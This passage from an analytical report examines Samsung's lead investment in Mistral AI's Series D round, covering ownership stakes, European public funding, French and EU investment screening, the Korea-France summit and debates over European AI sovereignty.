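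Samsung Electronics is not yet a shareholder, user and supplier all at once in any of the three relationships. It is a prospective supplier to OpenAI and perhaps a user of its products, but it has not announced a shareholding. It owns shares in Anthropic, but SDS arranged the use of Claude, and the custom chip is still only the subject of reported talks. It is a shareholder in Mistral and will use its models, but it has announced no sales to the company. The Anthropic relationship would come closest to combining all three roles if Samsung won the chip order.

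The roles do not obviously strengthen one another either, since Samsung does not need shares in AI companies to sell them memory. In a July headline, 이데일리 reported that Samsung had agreed on a $200 billion AI collaboration with Broadcom, which helps other companies design AI chips. If even a small part of that turns into orders, it will matter far more to Samsung than anything Mistral is likely to buy.

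The other reading is that Samsung has more cash than it can quickly spend on plants, and is buying small stakes in several AI companies in case one becomes important. The amounts and the choice of competing companies fit this reading. It would also explain why Samsung has not tied the investments to published supply contracts.

Such stakes protect Samsung against backing the wrong developer, but not against a collapse in demand for AI, when memory prices and the value of AI companies would probably fall together. The Mistral stake is also too small to offset a bad year for memory. If Samsung paid €1 billion and the stake's value rose tenfold, Samsung would gain about 14 trillion won, equal to 12 days of operating profit at the third quarter's rate. Its chip division lost about that much in 2023.

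Samsung's multi-year supply contracts give it better protection against a downturn. 정 reported that Samsung plans to use such contracts to secure stable buyers, and 박 reported that it already has them with several global customers.

The shares therefore look more like a small bet than a necessary part of a plan. The technical agreement looks more important to Samsung's strategy, because higher yields would help in both businesses where it is trying to catch up. It is unclear why Samsung led the round rather than joining as an ordinary investor, as it did at Anthropic. It may have wanted a claim on the time of Mistral's best engineers, who are harder to get than its software. A supply contract, a larger investment in Mistral's next round or the use of its models across several chip plants would be signs of a more deliberate plan.

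Samsung's investors have had larger matters to consider than the Mistral deal. Its shares fell 5% on 29 October, the day it published its full third-quarter results, according to a headline in 이데일리. The record profit had already been public for about three weeks. Samsung also expected the memory shortage to worsen in 2027, which should have helped the shares.

Much of that day's coverage was about how much profit Samsung would return to shareholders. *삼성전자, 분기 107조 벌었다···세계 빅테크 새 역사(종합)* (고, 2026) reported that Samsung planned to return up to 110 trillion won and had confirmed a cash dividend of about 30 trillion won. *삼성전자 분기 영업익 107조 시대…'75조' 주주환원 향방 1월 결정* (김, 2026) reported that the company would decide in January how to distribute about 75 trillion won. The cash dividend alone is about 19 times the reported ceiling on the Mistral investment.

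## A Korean lead investor and European control of AI

Samsung's investment makes Mistral's ownership slightly less European but does not give the Korean company control. European public investors also bought shares in the round, though they probably could not have replaced Samsung. European organisations that run Mistral's open models on their own machines can keep doing so whoever owns the shares. Mistral still relies on American processors and Asian memory.

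### Three meanings of "sovereign AI"

Mistral AI defines sovereign AI as AI whose users control the data, models, computing and systems in daily use. For example, a hospital using a model to summarise patients' records would keep the records on its own servers and adapt the model to its doctors' vocabulary. It would own or reserve the processors so that another customer's demand or a sudden price rise could not interrupt the service. It would also record which version of the model wrote each summary so that staff could trace mistakes.

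This definition does not depend on nationality. A French ministry that uses Mistral's models through an American cloud service may not meet it, while Samsung's chip division, running the models on its own machines in Korea, should. Samsung stressed this benefit in September, promising "total control over its mission-critical technologies".

Some European politicians want Europeans to own the leading AI developers, so that people in Europe decide what research to do, what to charge and whom to serve. Others want Europe to be able to keep building and running AI if a foreign company or government cut off supplies. Achieving one goal doesn't guarantee the other. A developer with only French shareholders would still depend on Nvidia's chips, and a Chinese open-weight model on a German server gives its user a good deal of control even though no European owns its developer.

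### What the deal changes

Users who already have Mistral's open models can keep using them after Samsung's investment. Mistral released Mistral Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run, change and sell the model. Mistral cannot revoke the licence for users who follow its terms, and could not do so even if Samsung owned the whole company.

But models become outdated quickly, so if Mistral kept its best future models private, its customers would have a working model that fell further behind each month. Ownership therefore affects users' control in the long run, because shareholders can influence what a company releases, though one with a few percent cannot decide this alone. Customers who rent Mistral's computing capacity are more exposed than those with their own machines, since they also need Mistral to stay in business and honour its contracts.

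On the day of the announcement, Boero (2026) asked in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?* how far Mistral was still French, given its American, Asian and Gulf backers. Of the 23 investors that Mistral named in the Series D, nine have their headquarters in the United States, nine are from the EU, one is Korean and one is British. The other three (DST Global, Headline and Index Ventures) are hard to assign to one country. None is from the Gulf, though the Abu Dhabi company MGX is a partner in Mistral's planned campus near Paris.

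Counting investors gives little idea of how many shares each owns. Bloomberg estimated in September 2025 that each of the three founders held at least 8% of Mistral. If they have neither bought nor sold shares since, the Series D diluted them to about 6.9% each, or 21% together. ASML holds at least 9.5%, which brings the European stakes that can be estimated to about 30%. Other European investors also own shares, but nobody outside the company can say whether Europeans hold a majority. Mistral is in any case a French company, subject to French law and run by its founders.

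The deal has done least for independence from suppliers. No European company makes HBM, or AI processors that could replace Nvidia's in Mistral's data centres. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI processors to 17 of the EU's 27 members. France was exempt, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025 before it took effect, but a later administration could issue a similar one.

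Resilience Media expected Samsung to contribute money and perhaps equipment to Mistral's infrastructure. Better access to memory would make Mistral less vulnerable to shortages but no less dependent on Korea. Mistral already depended on Korea before Samsung invested, because two of the three HBM makers are Korean, and it would still do so if Samsung sold its shares.

### European public money in the round

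The Scaleup Europe Fund, one of the two co-leads, gave the round a public European investor. The European Commission set up the fund so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, as Stanciuc explained. It aims to raise about €5 billion from the EU and European institutions. The founding investors that the Commission named in 2025 included Novo Holdings of Denmark, the Dutch pension manager APG and the Wallenberg family's investment company in Sweden. Denmark's state-owned export and investment fund committed €200 million (Didymus, 2026, *EIFO anchors EQT-managed European scaleup fund with €200m commitment*).

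The Commission hired EQT to manage the fund rather than choosing the investments itself, and Christian Sinding, EQT's former chief executive, chairs the investment committee. According to Digi.no's *EQT-topp skal lede nytt EU-fond*, Sinding said the aim was to find the next Spotify and enough capital in Europe to stop such companies moving to the United States "one by one". *Europe's $6B Tech Fund Just Made Its First Big Investment* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reported in August that the fund, which opened in June 2026, had made its first investment in ICEYE, a Finnish satellite company. Mistral's round followed within weeks.

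Mistral fits the fund's purpose well because it is a large European company in a field that the EU considers strategic, and it needed more money than European venture firms usually provide. But the fund is small for a round of this size. *Încep finanțările de câte 30-300 milioane EUR pentru companiile tech europene* (Zamfir, 2026) reports that the fund plans to invest between €30 million and €300 million in each company. If it kept to that range, it supplied at most a tenth of the Series D and owns at most 1.4% of Mistral. Investing the €1 billion that Samsung reportedly considered would have taken a fifth of the fund's capital.

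The fund therefore invested alongside foreign investors instead of replacing them. Its co-lead title may have mattered as much politically as financially. Citing Bloomberg, *Miljardregn över europeiska AI-jätten när svenska EQT kliver in* (Colliander, 2026) described Samsung, PSG Equity and the fund as leading the round jointly, a more equal arrangement than the one in Mistral's announcement.

Two other public investors took part. Bpifrance, which the French state and the state financial institution Caisse des Dépôts own almost equally, was already a shareholder. It is also a partner in the planned campus near Paris, and Caisse des Dépôts has reserved some of Mistral's computing capacity. French public bodies are therefore owners, partners and customers of Mistral, which gives the French government more ways to influence the company than Bpifrance's shares alone would.

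The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, which had signed a partnership with Mistral in 2025, bought shares in the company for the first time. Mistral did not say how much Luxembourg paid or why it invested. Luxembourg also supports European technology companies indirectly. In November, it and six other EU countries together committed around €2 billion to a scheme run by the European Investment Bank Group, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026). The scheme invests in venture funds, which then choose the companies.

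Pension funds, banks and insurers hold most of Europe's long-term savings. In September, two weeks after Mistral's round, the Commission and the European Investment Bank Group launched a voluntary pact to bring more of that money into growing technology companies. Thirteen institutions had said they intended to take part, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU investors pact seeks to unlock €20 billion for tech scale-ups* (2026). If they follow through, Mistral may have a better chance of finding a European lead investor for its next round.

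### Foreign-investment screening

France can block or attach conditions to some foreign investments in sensitive companies. Investors from outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) need the economy minister's approval in the cases below.

| What the investor acquires | Does this describe Samsung's purchase? |
|---|---|
| Control of a French company | Nothing published suggests it |
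| All or part of a French company's line of business | No, it bought shares |
| More than 25% of the votes in a French company | No, the whole Series D came to at most 14.3% |
| More than 10% of the votes in a French company listed on a regulated stock market | No, Mistral is not listed |

At the Series D price, Samsung would have needed to spend more than €5 billion to pass the 25% threshold, far more than the whole round. Any shares its venture arm still holds would also count toward it, but they are probably too few to matter. Samsung would most plausibly face a review if the unpublished shareholders' agreement gave it unusually strong rights that amounted to control.

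Mistral's work would probably count as sensitive if Samsung ever crossed a threshold. France's list of sensitive activities covers research on AI meant for fields such as defence and cybersecurity, and Mistral has a framework agreement to supply the French armed forces. A stock market listing would lower the relevant threshold to 10%, still well above Samsung's likely stake.

When the rules do apply, the minister can demand a great deal. Economy minister Roland Lescure told the Assemblée nationale that the state had imposed "extremely strict" conditions on the buyer of LMB Aerospace, a French supplier that was about to return to American ownership. In another exchange about a foreign takeover, a deputy described conditions that included keeping strategic work in France and giving the state a special share with power over certain assets. Both cases concerned the purchase of a company, and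 France would have much less reason to impose such terms on a small shareholder.

Under a 2019 EU regulation, the Commission and other member states can comment on a foreign investment, but the country receiving it decides whether to allow it. The regulation sets no percentage threshold. It covers investments that create lasting and direct links with a company, including those that let the investor participate effectively in its management, but not purely financial holdings. A technology partnership makes Samsung's stake more than purely financial, but neither company has disclosed the rights that would determine whether Samsung has an effective part in managing Mistral.

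In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a stricter regulation that will require every member state to screen certain sensitive investments, including some in AI. The requirement will apply only after an 18-month transition, so it could not have covered a purchase in September 2026.

Neither Mistral nor Samsung mentioned a review or a pending approval when they announced the deal. This does not rule out a review, because France publishes annual totals rather than individual decisions, and companies can ask the ministry in advance whether a purchase needs approval.

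The thresholds mainly concern votes and control, so they also miss commercial influence, which may matter more here. Samsung could become important to Mistral as a customer or a supplier of scarce memory without buying another share.

### The September summit

President Lee's visit to France returned Macron's April trip to Seoul and marked 140 years of diplomatic relations. The two countries signed 16 agreements before and during the visit, nine of them on 8 September, according to The Korea Times' *Lee's trip to France builds fresh momentum to deepen 140-year-old relationship* (2026). The 16 agreements covered technology, defence, nuclear energy, space and culture. Samsung's agreement with Mistral was one of three between companies during the visit, and the other two concerned cosmetics and nuclear fuel.

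The most relevant government agreement was a memorandum on AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. It followed a letter of intent on the same subjects that the two countries signed during Macron's visit, as the French treasury, the Direction générale du Trésor, recorded. The memorandum is meant to help each country's AI start-ups enter the other's market and to encourage joint research by companies and research institutions, according to Say Hi Korean's *이재명·마크롱 정상회담···한·불 협력문건 16건 채택, 국방·AI·반도체 협력 확대* (2026), a reprint of a Korean government article. The article mentions no budget or specific projects. A second memorandum covers industrial policy and trade.

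Lee also repeated the two countries' goal of raising annual trade to $20 billion by 2030. He had already announced it in April, as a statement from South Korea's presidential office shows, though some coverage presented it as a result of the summit.

About 30 business leaders and officials then met at a round table near the Élysée. Naver and Mistral agreed to expand their work on sovereign AI and "AI factories", large data centres that train and run AI, according to Financial News' *FKI Holds Korea-France Business Roundtable* (2026). They also discussed entering markets in other countries together, according to Seong's *President Lee Jae Myung Calls for Expanded Korea-France R&D and Investment* (2026). Other participants suggested combining the hardware of Quandela, a French quantum-computing company, with Korean chipmaking. President Lee said joint research and large joint investments could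 shorten development times compared with each country working alone.

The South Korean government publicly promoted the Samsung deal more than the French government did. The Korean presidential office presented it as a boost to cooperation between the two countries. The Korea Times' *Korea, France expand cooperation on military info, logistics, defense industry* (2026) quotes Macron on peace on the Korean Peninsula and shipping in the Middle East, but not on Mistral.

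Diplomacy probably helped the deal but was not the reason for it. Mensch went to Seoul for the state visit in April and sat beside Samsung's chairman, and the September summit gave both companies a date to work towards. But Mistral was already looking for €3 billion in June, other investors joined on the same day, and none of the published summit agreements obliged Samsung to invest. A memorandum without a budget also gives a company as profitable as Samsung little reason to invest.

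### Whether Korean money widens Europe's choices

American companies sell the strongest closed AI models, and Chinese companies release the strongest open ones. The argument in favour of the investment is that European customers who want neither have few alternatives, so funding that keeps Mistral competitive preserves a choice for them, regardless of where the money comes from.

Stanciuc added that manufacturers suit Mistral better than American venture investors do. ASML and Samsung both run factories and have secrets to protect, and Mistral's main selling point is that customers keep control of their data and systems. Mistral AI made much the same argument, presenting the two companies' investments as a sign of confidence in its approach. Samsung also has less reason than Microsoft or Google to steer Mistral's customers elsewhere, because it does not sell a competing AI service to European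 businesses, although it owns shares in Anthropic, which sells one.

South Korea is also a plausible partner for the EU. At a summit in June, the two sides agreed to work more closely on investment, supply chains and advanced technology, according to the South Korean presidential office's *제11차 한-EU 정상회담 공동성명* (2026). The dependence is also mutual, since Samsung cannot make its most advanced chips without ASML's machines.

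Still, a Korean investor is not entirely independent of the United States and China, the two powers to which Europe wants alternatives. Samsung has a large memory plant in China and needs American permission to send some equipment there. In 2025, Washington replaced the plant's standing exemption with yearly licences. Samsung would be reluctant to defy American export controls for a French company in which it owns a few percent.

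In Atlantico's *L'IA souveraine en location* ("Sovereign AI for rent", 2026), Frédéric Dulin argued that the capital, processors and distribution behind Europe's sovereign AI remain largely foreign, and that the Samsung deal illustrates the problem. This is a strong objection to the idea that Mistral makes Europe self-sufficient. It is weaker against Mistral's own definition, because a customer with the weights and its own servers does not need a French shareholder, or even a French supplier, to keep its system running.

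The three kinds of foreign dependence are also not equally serious. A foreign shareholder has limited power to harm Mistral, because investors cannot normally take their money back once they have paid for new shares. A processor supplier can refuse the next order. Foreign distributors, such as the American cloud services that offer Mistral's models, can stop selling them, though Mistral could still reach customers directly. Refusing Samsung's money would not have reduced the most serious dependence, on Nvidia, and would have left Mistral with less to spend on its own data centres.

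Lescure, the minister, had a different concern: European AI sovereignty needs a group of companies and cannot depend only on Mistral, according to Il Foglio's *Mistral AI is growing in France* (2026). The newspaper agreed that one success did not give Europe a real AI industry. This counts against treating the round as proof that Europe has caught up, though not against Samsung's investment itself. It also suggests that the more public money European governments put into one favourite, the harder it may become for a second company to compete.

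Mensch said the new money would help bring AI into European factories, from Airbus to ASML, Il Foglio reported. But the project announced alongside the round is for Samsung's chip plants, and it will need some of the engineers that European customers also want. Mistral can argue that a developer limited to Europe would have less revenue for research, and that working with Samsung should improve its tools for other manufacturers. How much European factories benefit from that work depends partly on whether Samsung lets Mistral reuse what the two companies build together.
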